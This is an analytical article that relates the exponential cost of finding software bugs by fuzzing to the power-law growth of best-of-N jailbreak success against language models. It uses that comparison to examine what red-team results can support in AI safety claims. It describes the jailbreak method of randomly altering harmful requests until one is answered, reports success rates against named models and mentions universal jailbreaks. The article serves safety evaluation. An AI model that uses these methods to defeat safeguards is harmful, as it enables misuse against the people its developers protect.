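# The exponential cost of finding bugs by fuzzing, the power law of best-of-N jailbreaking, and the attacker budget a safety claim must withstand

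## Fuzzing, repeated jailbreak attempts and safety claims: the shared model of random search

Fuzzing tests software by running it on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends an AI language model many randomly altered versions of the same forbidden request until one draws a harmful answer. Both are random searches for rare failures, and developers use both on their own systems to try to find them before attackers do. A developer who tests a system heavily and finds no failure still has to ask how much more searching an attacker could do before finding one.

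Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ask a version of this question about Google, which had been fuzzing its own and other people's software on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose Google stops finding bugs, then runs its fuzzers for a month on a hundred times as many machines, finds five more critical bugs and fixes them. What would an attacker find in a month with the same tools and two or a hundred times as many machines as Google used in that month? Böhme and Falk concluded from their experiments that the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of new bugs to be found in a given time. For language models, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found a power law in the number of attempts instead.

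Events in 2026 made the question pressing for AI developers. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June after extensive red-teaming (attacks by people the developer recruits), according to SecurityWeek. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that unlocked the model's hacking abilities. Kahn (2026), in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6*, reports that the US government responded with export controls and that Anthropic had to disable the model temporarily for all users. The UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its release. OpenAI worked to block them, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones.

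### What a fuzzer does

A fuzzer generates random or mutated inputs for a program and checks for crashes or newly executed code. A blackbox fuzzer uses no information about the tested program's internals. It creates inputs from scratch or randomly changes valid ones, such as an image file.

In a talk for Never Work in Theory, a series on software research, Böhme used a toy program that reads four characters and crashes only on "bad!". Each character can take 256 values, so a blackbox fuzzer guessing at random needs 256⁴, or about four billion, inputs on average to find the crash. Böhme's machine generated that many in 6.3 seconds.

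A greybox fuzzer records which branches of the code each input runs, called its coverage, and keeps any input that reaches a new branch as a starting point for further changes. The toy program checks characters one after another, so an input that begins with "b" gets one branch further than the rest. The fuzzer saves that input and then only has to find the "a". Changing one random character at a time, it needs about a thousand tries for the first letter and about two thousand for the second, because it now also has to pick the right one of two saved inputs. The whole word takes about 10,000 tries, compared with four billion for blind guessing.

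### Jailbreaks and repeated sampling

A jailbreak is an input designed to bypass a model's safety measures so that it produces something its developer meant it to withhold. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic's *testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* defines as vulnerabilities that consistently bypass the safety measures across many topics. An attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't need a separate search for each request.

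Repeating a request to a language model can produce a different answer because the answers are random. The model writes its answer in small pieces, and for each piece it computes a probability for every possible continuation. The system then draws one, using a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 it follows the model's probabilities, while at temperature 0 it takes the most likely piece every time. Hughes and colleagues note that even at temperature 0, hosted models do not repeat themselves perfectly, because of rounding and the way providers spread the computation over machines. The same request can therefore get fifty refusals and then an answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that testers who see one refusal cannot rule out a harmful response to the identical request on a later draw.

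Best-of-N jailbreaking adds its own variation by altering the request each time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a count of N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ, through randomness either in the input or in the target and its defences. An attacker who keeps sending the same text to a system that always answers it the same way learns nothing after the first attempt.

An attempt is one input sent to the program or model under test, with its output checked for failure. A crash is easy to recognize, but a person or a program has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the choice of judge can change the measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* repeated unchanged requests and found an apparent success rate of 100% with a check that looked only for phrases of refusal, but 50% when another language model graded the answers.

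The per-attempt success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt by a given search method triggers a given failure. It depends on both the target and the method. For the same bug in the toy program, p is about one in four billion if the fuzzer guesses all four characters, and about one in a thousand if it starts from "bad?" and changes one character at random.

### Safety claims

A safety claim is a statement, backed by evidence, that a system will not fail in a stated way against a stated attacker. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers build such claims into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of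 a safety case: an argument, the evidence for it, an objective (that the system is safe enough) and a scope (the conditions under which the argument is valid).

The scope of a safety claim about deliberate misuse includes the attacker. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) imagine a developer who claims that an AI assistant, with its safeguards on, keeps expected harm below some threshold. They specify the attacker as a novice with less than $30,000. Part of the evidence is a curve for each red team member, relating the time they spent evading the safeguards to the number of harmful requests that got through.

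The claim "We tested it thoroughly and found nothing" does not specify an attacker. Feakins and colleagues complain that much work on safety cases for AI argues this way, presenting a system as safe because its developer could not find problems at deployment. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. The complaint seems fair, but Clymer and colleagues' example relies heavily on what a red team managed to do, so it matters what a search of a given size can rule out.

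The same goes for public test results. FAR.AI, a research group, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. For those two models, the result applies only to the budget and methods the testers used.

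### One target

Take a single failure and a search method that triggers it with probability p on every attempt, independently of what happened before. One attempt misses with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. So the chance of at least one success within n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Böhme and Falk use this formula for a single bug. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) starts with the same formula for jailbreaks and treats each attempt as a trial with an unknown success probability.

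If p is 1/1000, the chance that a thousand attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. That chance is 50% after 693 attempts, 95% after about 3,000 and 99% after about 4,600. For any small p, it is about 63% after 1/p attempts and about 95% after 3/p. If p is one in a million, reaching the same chance takes about a thousand times as many attempts.

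For small numbers of attempts the curve is nearly a straight line. A hundred attempts at p = 1/1000 succeed with probability 9.5%, just under a hundred times the chance of one. Böhme and Falk compare this to a lottery, where eight tickets give eight times the chance of winning that one does. Once success becomes likely, the chance grows more slowly than the number of attempts, because more attempts hit a target that an earlier one has already hit. Böhme and Falk illustrate this with dice, where rolling six instead of one raises the chance of at least one six only by a factor of four.

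Suppose a developer makes 1,000 attempts to trigger a failure that occurs with probability p = 1/1000 per attempt, a value the developer doesn't know. The developer has a 37% chance of finding nothing. An attacker who then makes 3,000 fresh attempts on the unchanged model, using the same method and no special skill, has a 95% chance of success.

The formula holds only if p is constant, as it is for a blackbox fuzzer. In greybox fuzzing, p rises as the tool saves better starting points, so Böhme and Falk limit their mathematical analysis to the blackbox case and offer it only as a partial explanation of how greybox fuzzers behave. The assumption also fails for a human attacker who learns from each refusal.

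### Logarithmic, power-law and exponential growth

People use "exponential" loosely for anything that grows fast, but the laws of fuzzing and jailbreaking are hard to follow unless the word has a stricter meaning. In the table, N quadruples from each row to the next.

| N | Logarithmic growth: log₂ N | Power-law growth: √N | Exponential growth: 2^N |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
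| 16 | 4 | 4 | 65,536 |
| 64 | 6 | 8 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 256 | 8 | 16 | about 1.2 × 10^77 |

Under logarithmic growth, multiplying N by four adds a fixed amount to the result, here 2. Under a power law, it multiplies the result by a fixed factor. That factor is also 2 here because the square root is N raised to the power 0.5, and other exponents give other factors. Exponential growth is much faster, since adding 1 to N doubles the result here, whether N goes from 1 to 2 or from 255 to 256.

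On linear axes, the logarithm and the square root both rise quickly at first and then more slowly. Up to N = 16 they would be hard to tell apart by eye, and they are equal at two points in the table. The exponential stays near the bottom of the plot at first, then rises off the top.

Logarithmic axes, which give the same space to every multiplication by ten, make it easier to distinguish logarithmic growth, power laws and exponential growth. Logarithmic growth is a straight line when only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, which is how Böhme and Falk plot their discoveries. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, as in the plot by Hughes and colleagues, and its slope is the exponent. Exponential growth is a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic.

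A power law can describe a quantity that falls as well as one that rises. For example, 1/√N halves each time N quadruples, and it plots as a straight line sloping down on log-log axes. The jailbreak law is a falling power law. The "exponential cost" of finding bugs means that the number of inputs needed grows exponentially with the number of bugs, which is equivalent to the number of bugs growing logarithmically with the number of inputs. If N inputs find log₂ N bugs, then ten bugs take 1,024 inputs and twenty take about a million.

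### Many targets of unequal difficulty

The curve for one target is S-shaped on a logarithmic horizontal axis, unlike any of the three. It stays close to zero for a long stretch, rises steeply around 1/p attempts, and flattens near one. Böhme and Falk place its steepest point at a success probability of 1 − 1/e, the 63% mentioned earlier. If all the failures in a system had the same p, the expected share found would follow this curve, and a tester could calculate the rest of it from an estimate of p.

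Real systems have many possible failures, and some are far easier to trigger than others. Each has its own S-curve, centred on its own 1/p, and the expected number of failures found after n attempts at each is the sum of 1 − (1 − p)^n over all of them. Using the average p in this formula can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose 50 harmful requests have p = 1/10 and another 50 have p = 1/100,000. The average is about 1/20, and a request with that p would succeed within 100 attempts more than 99% of the time. But 100 attempts on each request would break the 50 easy ones and almost certainly none of the others. After 1,000 attempts on each, the expected total is still only 50.5, so a tester might conclude that the other 50 were safe. After 100,000 attempts on each, the expected total is about 82.

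Published break rates need the same care. Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models, reports break rates per attempt, averaged over many people, goals and tricks. In its November 2026 challenge, the rates ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to break to 11.4% for the easiest, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. At 0.3%, the one-target formula gives a 95% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts, but this treats an average as the rate for a single target.

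The tracker also gives totals for 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages, or nearly 1,300 each on average. About 2.8% of the messages produced a break. If every message had carried an independent 2.8% chance, a participant would have had a 94% chance of at least one break after a hundred messages. Only about a quarter of the participants ever got one. Some of the others presumably gave up after a few messages. Unequal skill and unequally hard targets probably explain much of the rest, though the totals are not enough to separate these causes.

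So the total curve depends on how many failures have each value of p. At large budgets it depends almost entirely on those with the smallest values, the hard tail, where a test of ordinary length produces few successes or none.

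## What the fuzzing experiments found: each new bug costs exponentially more

Testers don't know how likely an input is to trigger a bug that no one has found yet, so they can only run a fuzzer and record how the total number of discoveries grows. Böhme and Falk did this with 294 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that each doubling of the number of inputs added about the same number of discoveries, or fewer.

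In the statistics of fuzzing, a species is one distinct thing that a fuzzer can discover, such as a bug or a branch of code. The discovery curve gives the expected number of species found after a given number of attempts. Bugs are rare, so most of Böhme and Falk's data concern code coverage.

### The experiments

Böhme and Falk used two popular greybox fuzzers. LibFuzzer, from Google, tests single components of a program, while AFL runs the whole program. Most of the programs they tested came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Another 25 came from Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, in which every program has at least one known vulnerability. The last six included the video tool ffmpeg and the network analyser Wireshark.

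The experiments used only OSS-Fuzz programs that could be fuzzed for more than a few minutes without crashing or running out of new code to reach. They also excluded the starting inputs that each project supplies, because a fuzzer that began with those often found almost nothing more. These choices left room for discovery, but they also put the fuzzers in a much easier position than one that has already been running on a mature project for years.

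In the table, an edge is a branch of the code, and a feature is a branch together with how often an input runs it. Seeds are the inputs that AFL saves as starting points, and map coverage is the share of AFL's coverage table that is filled.

| Programs | Fuzzer | Runs per program | Species | R² of a straight-line fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz | LibFuzzer | 4 of 6 hours | Runs that crashed | 98.8% |
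| | | | Features | 99.9% |
| | | | Edges | 99.6% |
| 25 from the Fuzzer Test Suite | LibFuzzer | 20 of 6 hours | Vulnerabilities | 97.3% and 98.6% |
| 12 of those 25 | LibFuzzer | 20 of 6 hours | Features | 98.1% on average |
| | | | Edges | 96.9% on average |
| 6 others | AFL | 10 of 96 hours (libxml2: 90 days) | Seeds | 81% to 99.9% |
| | | | Map coverage | 73% to 98% |

R² is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, so at 100% every point lies on the line. Here, the number of machines is on a logarithmic axis.

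"Machines" in these results is shorthand for inputs per minute. Böhme and Falk ran each fuzzing campaign on a single processor core. To work out what eight machines would find in 45 minutes, they took a six-hour run and divided the times in its log by eight. The number of machines on the horizontal axis therefore represents the length of a single run.

LibFuzzer's results were close to a straight line almost everywhere. In the test suite, fuzzing for eight minutes on 32 machines instead of one exposed roughly four more vulnerabilities, a little less than one for each doubling of machines.

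AFL's results were worse for the tester. For three of the six programs, each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of seeds. For the other three, each doubling added less than the one before. Map coverage mostly flattened too, and in Wireshark it was no higher with 64 machines than with eight. But in libxml2, a library for reading XML files, map coverage suddenly began to climb. Böhme and Falk ran AFL on it for 90 days, the equivalent of 2,880 machines for 45 minutes, and found two separate straight stretches, each with an R² above 99%.

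### Three laws

Böhme and Falk sum up their results in three empirical laws, about new species, the same species again, and one particular species.

When the number of machines grows exponentially, the number of new species found in a given time grows at most linearly. It grew more slowly than that for the AFL programs whose curves flattened. Finding linearly more new species in the same time therefore takes at least exponentially more machines, which is the "exponential cost" in the paper's title.

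Adding machines proportionally reduces the time needed to find the same species again. Böhme and Falk write that exponentially more machines find them "exponentially faster", meaning that with 2^x times the machines, the search takes 1/2^x of the time. One machine needed five hours and 55 minutes to make 166 of the OSS-Fuzz campaigns crash, and 512 machines would need about 42 seconds. Böhme and Falk got the times for 512 machines by dividing the original timestamps by 512, so the speedup follows from their assumptions. It is a reasonable result, but it isn't evidence about how real machines work together.

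The chance of finding one given species follows the S-curve of the one-target formula. Böhme and Falk plotted how often LibFuzzer would find each of 12 vulnerabilities within 20 seconds on one to 1,024 machines. It found the one in c-ares, a networking library, in all 20 runs on a single machine. It never found those in harfbuzz and lcms. With more machines, it went from almost never finding several others to almost always finding them, though the number of machines needed varied. These curves are more informative than the 42 seconds, because the fuzzers were greybox and the rescaling doesn't force their results into the shape that the blackbox formula predicts.

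Here too, "exponentially" means in proportion to the number of machines. As with lottery tickets, doubling the machines roughly doubles a small chance of finding a given bug. This seems to conflict with a total that rises by only a fixed amount per doubling, because if every undiscovered bug becomes twice as likely to turn up, the number of new bugs should double as well.

### From one bug to the total

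For a blackbox fuzzer, the discovery curve is the sum of the one-target curves of all S species, where pᵢ is the per-attempt success probability for species i:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n], summed over i = 1, …, S

Doubling the attempts adds S(2n) − S(n). To gauge its size, suppose there is a series of species, each with half the p of the one before. The table shows how the doubling affects each species. The first column, n × p, is the average number of times the search would hit the species before the doubling.

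| n × p before doubling | Chance of discovery before | Chance after | Gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 98.2% | 100.0% | 1.8 points |
| 2 | 86.5% | 98.2% | 11.7 |
| 1 | 63.2% | 86.5% | 23.3 |
| 1/2 | 39.3% | 63.2% | 23.9 |
| 1/4 | 22.1% | 39.3% | 17.2 |
| 1/8 | 11.8% | 22.1% | 10.4 |
| 1/16 | 6.1% | 11.8% | 5.7 |
| 1/32 | 3.1% | 6.1% | 3.0 |
| All smaller values together | | | 3.1 |

Apart from rounding, the gains add up to 100 points, or one whole species, because each species' chance rises to where the next easier one's started. The intermediate chances cancel in the sum, leaving only the difference between the two ends of the ladder, where the chances are zero and one. Every species has now moved up one row, so the next doubling also adds one species. With d species on each step instead of one, every doubling adds d.

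The chance of finding a species does double for those far down the table, from 3.1% to 6.1% for example. But for species near the top, the chance is already close to 100%, so the search gains almost nothing more from them. On an even ladder, these two effects balance exactly.

Böhme and Falk checked this with a simulation of 1,000 species. They gave each species a 2^(−X) chance of being found by one machine within the time budget, drawing X uniformly at random between 0 and 32. This puts about 31 species in each doubling of difficulty, so each doubling of the number of machines should find about 31 more. The first three doublings add fewer, about 23, 26 and 29 on average, because no species has an X below 0. After that, each doubling adds close to 31. A million machines would find about 600 more species than one machine.

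With 100 species, the simulated curve is still close to a straight line. With ten it is bumpier, and with one it is the S-curve.

Böhme and Falk describe these probabilities as following a power law in which the second most common species is half as likely as the most common. That would be about right for 32 species. With 1,000 species spread over the same range of probabilities, each would be about 2% less likely than the next more common one. The straight line requires only that each halving of probability span the same number of species.

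The law therefore fails if the species all have similar probabilities. If 1,000 species each have a probability of 1/1000, the fuzzer finds 632 of them in the first 1,000 attempts, 865 in 2,000 and 982 in 4,000, leaving only 18 to find. Böhme and Falk name this case and that of a single species as exceptions to their law. They also simulated species with probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which makes most species easy to find, and the curve flattened.

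Each doubling of effort adds roughly the number of species at the difficulty the search has just reached, so on a logarithmic axis the curve bends upward if harder difficulty levels hold more species than easier ones, and flattens if they hold fewer. The straight line that Böhme and Falk found therefore depends on how difficulty is spread in the programs they tested, and mathematics alone does not guarantee it elsewhere.

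### Google's five bugs

In Böhme and Falk's example, Google finds and fixes five more critical bugs after increasing its number of machines a hundredfold. They say that an attacker with twice as many machines as Google then has would have about a 15% chance or less of finding an unknown critical bug. An attacker with a hundred times as many would find five or fewer.

Only the second figure follows from the logarithmic law. A factor of 100 is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 doublings. If those doublings found five bugs, one more should find 5/6.64 ≈ 0.75 bugs on average. If the remaining bugs are independent, the chance of finding at least one is a little over 50%.

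The 15% equals log 2 / log 100, the share of a hundredfold increase that one doubling covers on a log scale. That would be roughly the right chance if the hundredfold increase had turned up one bug, but it turned up five, and five times 0.15 is 0.75. The example's two figures are also inconsistent, because nearly seven doublings with a 15% chance each would produce about one bug in all, while Böhme and Falk expect up to five. The 15% looks like a slip, and a large one for anybody who uses the example as guidance.

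Even 0.75 is too low for this attacker, because it is the expected number of bugs for an attacker with only as many machines as Google. The attacker can't continue Google's search and has to start again, with the five bugs already gone. In the blackbox model, an attacker who makes m fresh attempts after Google's n finds, on average, S(n + m) − S(n) bugs that Google missed. An attacker with twice Google's machines raises the total number of attempts from n to 3n. That is 1.58 doublings, which gives 1.2 expected bugs and a chance of about 70% or more of finding at least one.

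The number of machines needed still grows exponentially. At this rate, each further bug takes about 2.5 times as many machines as the last, because multiplying by 2.5 five times gives roughly 100. Practitioners who saw the paper replied that better fuzzers would help more than extra machines.

Böhme and Falk recommend comparing fuzzers by how long they take to reach the same coverage, because a fuzzer that covers only slightly more code in the same time can be much better. In the simulation with 1,000 species, once the search has found about 650, finding an extra 5% in the same time takes twice as many machines.

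### How far the experiments reach

The high R² values are weaker evidence for a logarithmic curve than they look, because most of the LibFuzzer coverage results run from one machine to eight, only three doublings. If the true curve were a power law with exponent 0.3, each doubling would multiply the total by 1.23, yet a logarithm would still fit the values at one, two, four and eight machines with an R² of 99%. If the true curve were a square root, the R² would be nearly 98%.

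The vulnerability counts cover a wider range, from one machine to 256. If they followed the same power law with exponent 0.3, a logarithm would fit them over those eight doublings with an R² of only 95%, but Böhme and Falk measured 98.6%. These counts therefore favor the logarithm, though they include only a small number of vulnerabilities in 25 programs. Böhme and Falk have published the data, so other researchers can fit other curves.

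Each run could count at most one bug, because LibFuzzer stops at the first crash. The law therefore describes how many programs in a collection have yielded a bug, and the next discovery is usually a first crash in another program. Google is in a similar position with its hundreds of projects, but finding a sixth bug in a program that has already yielded five is a different problem. The evidence within single programs concerns only coverage.

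The main analysis assumes that fuzzers share every useful input instantly and without overhead. In a preliminary experiment, Böhme and Falk ran up to 32 fuzzers at once. Greybox fuzzers that did not share inputs scaled little better than blackbox fuzzers, while those that shared a pool of inputs scaled far better. In each case, coverage grew roughly in a straight line on the logarithmic axis, but the line was much flatter without sharing.

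A more basic gap is that the derivation covers only blackbox fuzzers, while every main experiment used greybox ones. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) call the error caused by a changing p "adaptive bias". Statistical methods that treat attempts as independent draws from one fixed distribution may systematically overestimate or underestimate when applied to a greybox fuzzer. The problem is still open. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that this bias prevents accurate estimates of how much code a fuzzer could ever reach. The agreement between Böhme and Falk's greybox data and their blackbox model is encouraging, but the model doesn't explain it.

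### Later tests with real machines and longer runs

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *UniFuzz*, tested parallel fuzzing with up to 128 real cores. They built a version of AFL in which a central scheduler hands out work to all cores, and ran it three times on each of 12 programs. They measured paths, AFL's name for the inputs it saves. The table shows how many new paths each doubling of computing time added for three of the programs, calculated from the paper's averages. Under the logarithmic law, the numbers in a row would be equal.

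| Program | 4 to 8 core-hours | 8 to 16 | 16 to 32 | 32 to 64 | 64 to 128 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| freetype | 335 | 336 | 2,078 | 2,957 | 4,620 |
| pdftotext | 93 | 41 | 166 | 74 | 131 |
| re2 | 440 | 266 | 331 | 148 | 30 |

The results for pdftotext, which extracts text from PDF files, are noisy and show no clear trend, and those for re2, a text-search library, flatten as some of Böhme and Falk's AFL programs did. Both fit "linearly or less", but the results for freetype, a font library, do not. On freetype, the fuzzer found about 28 to 36 new paths per million inputs until 64 core-hours, and about 20 per million after that. The number of paths therefore grew much closer to proportionally with the number of inputs than logarithmically.

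Zhou and colleagues themselves saw a different threat to the law. On average, their system found 28% more paths with 128 cores running for an hour than with one core running for 128 hours, although it should have found somewhat fewer because the cores have to coordinate. They attribute this to a quirk of AFL, which doubles the number of mutations a starting point gets once it leads to a new path. When two cores reach the same new path at the same time from different starting points, both starting points get the bonus, whereas on a single core only the first would. In a check on one program, they counted 1,501 such bonuses in the parallel system and 544 on the single core.

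This undermines Böhme and Falk's claim that free sharing gives a lower bound on the cost. It weakens the logarithmic law less, since an extra 28% at 128 core-hours is small next to the exponential cost. It also doesn't explain the freetype result, where ordinary AFL on one core found more with each doubling up to 64 hours.

*DynamiQ* (2025) presents another way of dividing work among parallel fuzzers. On 18 programs, going from five cores to ten raised average coverage by 3.43%, and going from five to 15 raised it by 6.65%. If coverage grew with the logarithm of the number of cores, tripling them would have gained 1.58 times as much as doubling them, or about 5.4%. The measured gain is closer to the 6.9% expected if coverage grew linearly. But with only three core counts, a small error in either measurement could explain the difference.

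Liyanage and colleagues provide the best data on longer runs on single programs. They ran AFL++, a successor to AFL, for a week on each of five programs and repeated this 30 times. The rate at which the fuzzer reached new code fell along a roughly straight line on log-log axes. Logarithmic growth in coverage would give this line a slope of exactly −1, because the rate would halve each time the running time doubled. A shallower slope means that coverage grows as a power law, and a steeper one means that it eventually levels off. The straight line is therefore consistent with Böhme and Falk's law but doesn't rule out the other two patterns. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) cites another seven-day experiment in which coverage grew logarithmically.

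Over years, the curve is no longer smooth, at least for bugs. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) plots the running total for projects with more than 200 bugs, and many of these totals rise in short bursts separated by slow periods. This is partly because Google's system shifts machines to programs where fuzzing is currently reaching new code, which makes the bursts steeper.

The programs also change. Shirai and colleagues analysed about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions in 878 projects. They found that fuzzing discovered bugs at a high rate early on, because many were already there when a project joined, while coverage kept rising later. They also cite an earlier study in which recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. Developers who keep writing new code keep adding easy-to-find bugs, so the discovery curve of a fixed program no longer describes the search.

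### Other curves from the same model

A data scientist at Microsoft had derived the same kind of discovery curve six years before Böhme and Falk and reached a different formula. Microsoft Research's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* (2014) starts from groups of bugs, each with its own discovery probability. For small p, the chance (1 − p)^N that N inputs all miss is almost exactly e^(−pN). The expected number of bugs is then

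U(N) = a₁(1 − e^(−p₁N)) + a₂(1 − e^(−p₂N)) + …

where a₁ is the number of bugs with probability p₁, and so on. The author reports that a single term already fits and extrapolates real fuzzing curves reasonably well, and that three terms fit almost perfectly.

A curve with one term levels off after a few multiples of 1/p₁ inputs, whereas a logarithm keeps rising. Both formulas are compatible with the same model. Microsoft's formula has a few large groups of bugs, while Böhme and Falk's law requires many small groups at evenly spaced difficulties. Over a limited range, either formula can approximate the other. Any real program has a finite number of bugs, so the logarithm must eventually stop fitting.

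The Microsoft post rightly warns against assuming a power law to justify a fuzzing budget, but some long-tailed distributions do produce one. *Empirical analysis and modeling of black-box mutational fuzzing* (Zhao and Liu, 2016) recorded 4,000 crashes from 363 distinct bugs and modelled the discovery probabilities with a long tail. Suppose, for illustration, that a bug's probability of discovery falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common bug is a hundredth as likely to be found as the first. A search of n attempts mostly finds the bugs with a probability above 1/n, and their number grows with √n. Four times as many inputs would then find about twice as many bugs. Logarithmic growth would eventually yield far fewer, although both models describe a few common bugs and many rare ones.

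Early data from a search may not be enough to choose between these curves. A Microsoft Research post describes two equally large groups of bugs, one far rarer than the other, much like the earlier example of 50 easy and 50 hard requests. Any early extrapolation then predicts about half the true total. The post concludes that a fuzzing curve allows only short or medium-term forecasts, whatever the formula. AFL's 90 days on libxml2 are a practical example, since a line through the first straight stretch of the curve would have missed the second.

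## What best-of-N jailbreaking measured

A jailbreak experiment starts from a fixed list of harmful requests and records which ones the model eventually answers, whereas someone who fuzzes a program doesn't know how many bugs it contains. Hughes and colleagues used such a list to measure how success grows with the number of attempts. They released their results in December 2024 and published them at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They attacked models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

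### The experiment

"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested its attack on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing jailbreaks. For each attempt, the attack altered the text of a request at random (by scrambling, capitalizing and replacing characters), sent it to the model at temperature 1, and had GPT-4o grade the answer. It moved to the next request once GPT-4o flagged an answer as harmful or after 10,000 attempts. People then read every flagged answer, and a request counted as broken only if they agreed that the answer was harmful. The attack did not use the results of failed attempts to choose later ones, so it resembles a blackbox fuzzer.

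The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the share of a fixed list of harmful requests that succeed at least once within N attempts each. It can be high even if the model refuses nearly every attempt. The choice of N can change which attack looks better. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* compared random text alterations with a model trained to write jailbreaks, using GPT-4.1-mini as the target. The trained model did better on the first attempt, but the random alterations had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

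### Success rates

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when each was asked once in plain text. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 41% after 100 altered attempts at each request and 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o's ASR rose from about 50% to 89% over the same range. The last two columns of the table give the exponent b for each tenfold increase in N, calculated from the published rates.

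| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | b, 100 to 1,000 | b, 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.9% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 92.5% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% | 0.26 | 0.24 |

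The attack also worked on images that contained the request as text and on spoken requests. After 7,200 attempts, it had succeeded on 25% to 88% of the image requests, depending on the model, and 59% to 87% of the spoken requests.

### The power-law fit

Hughes and colleagues fitted the curves with

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Here ASR is a fraction between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm, so −log(ASR) is positive and falls to zero when every request has succeeded. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it is 0.89 after 100 attempts, 0.47 after 1,000 and 0.25 after 10,000. Once most requests have succeeded, −log(ASR) is close to the share that has not. At an ASR of 90%, it is 0.105, and the remaining share is 0.10.

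The exponent b sets how fast this quantity falls. Making ten times as many attempts divides it by 10^b, which is about 2 if b is 0.3. On log-log axes, the fit is a straight line with slope −b. The constant a is the height of the line at N = 1, so a larger a means the first attempt is less likely to succeed.

Hughes and colleagues report that b is similar for many models, while the intercept varies a lot. In the table, the values of b are only loosely similar, ranging from about 0.25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini over the full range from 100 to 10,000 attempts. Halving −log(ASR) takes 16 times as many attempts at the lower value and about 4.4 times as many at the higher one. The corresponding value of a ranges from about 2 to 7, which would put success on the first attempt between 11% and 0.1%.

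A perfect power law would give the same b in both columns. The values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash come very close, which is good evidence for the law on those two models over this range. Against GPT-4o-mini, the attack improved faster than a power law. Its progress slowed down against Claude 3 Opus, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to human graders rejecting some of the flagged answers.

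To get smooth curves without many real runs, "Best-of-N Jailbreaking" used bootstrapping: it ran the attack once on each request, then resampled the recorded attempts. If a request first succeeded on attempt 1,000, its record has 999 failures and one success. Each simulated run draws from this record in random order until it reaches the success. The success is equally likely to be at any position, so this request has a 10% chance of succeeding within 100 simulated attempts. The paper averaged 100 simulated runs, picked values of N evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, left out the first five points and fitted a straight line to the rest.

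The resampling probably makes the success rates at smaller budgets too high. A request that first succeeded late counts as a partial success at smaller N, while one that succeeded early by luck still counts as a full success. The excess at any N equals the slope of the published curve at that point, measured per unit of ln N. By this estimate, only about 39% of the requests to GPT-4o and about 31% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had succeeded by attempt 100. The excess disappears at 10,000 attempts, so the true curves should be somewhat steeper than the fitted ones.

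### Forecasts

To test whether the power law could predict attack success rates, Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts missed the final attack success rate by 4.6 percentage points on average.

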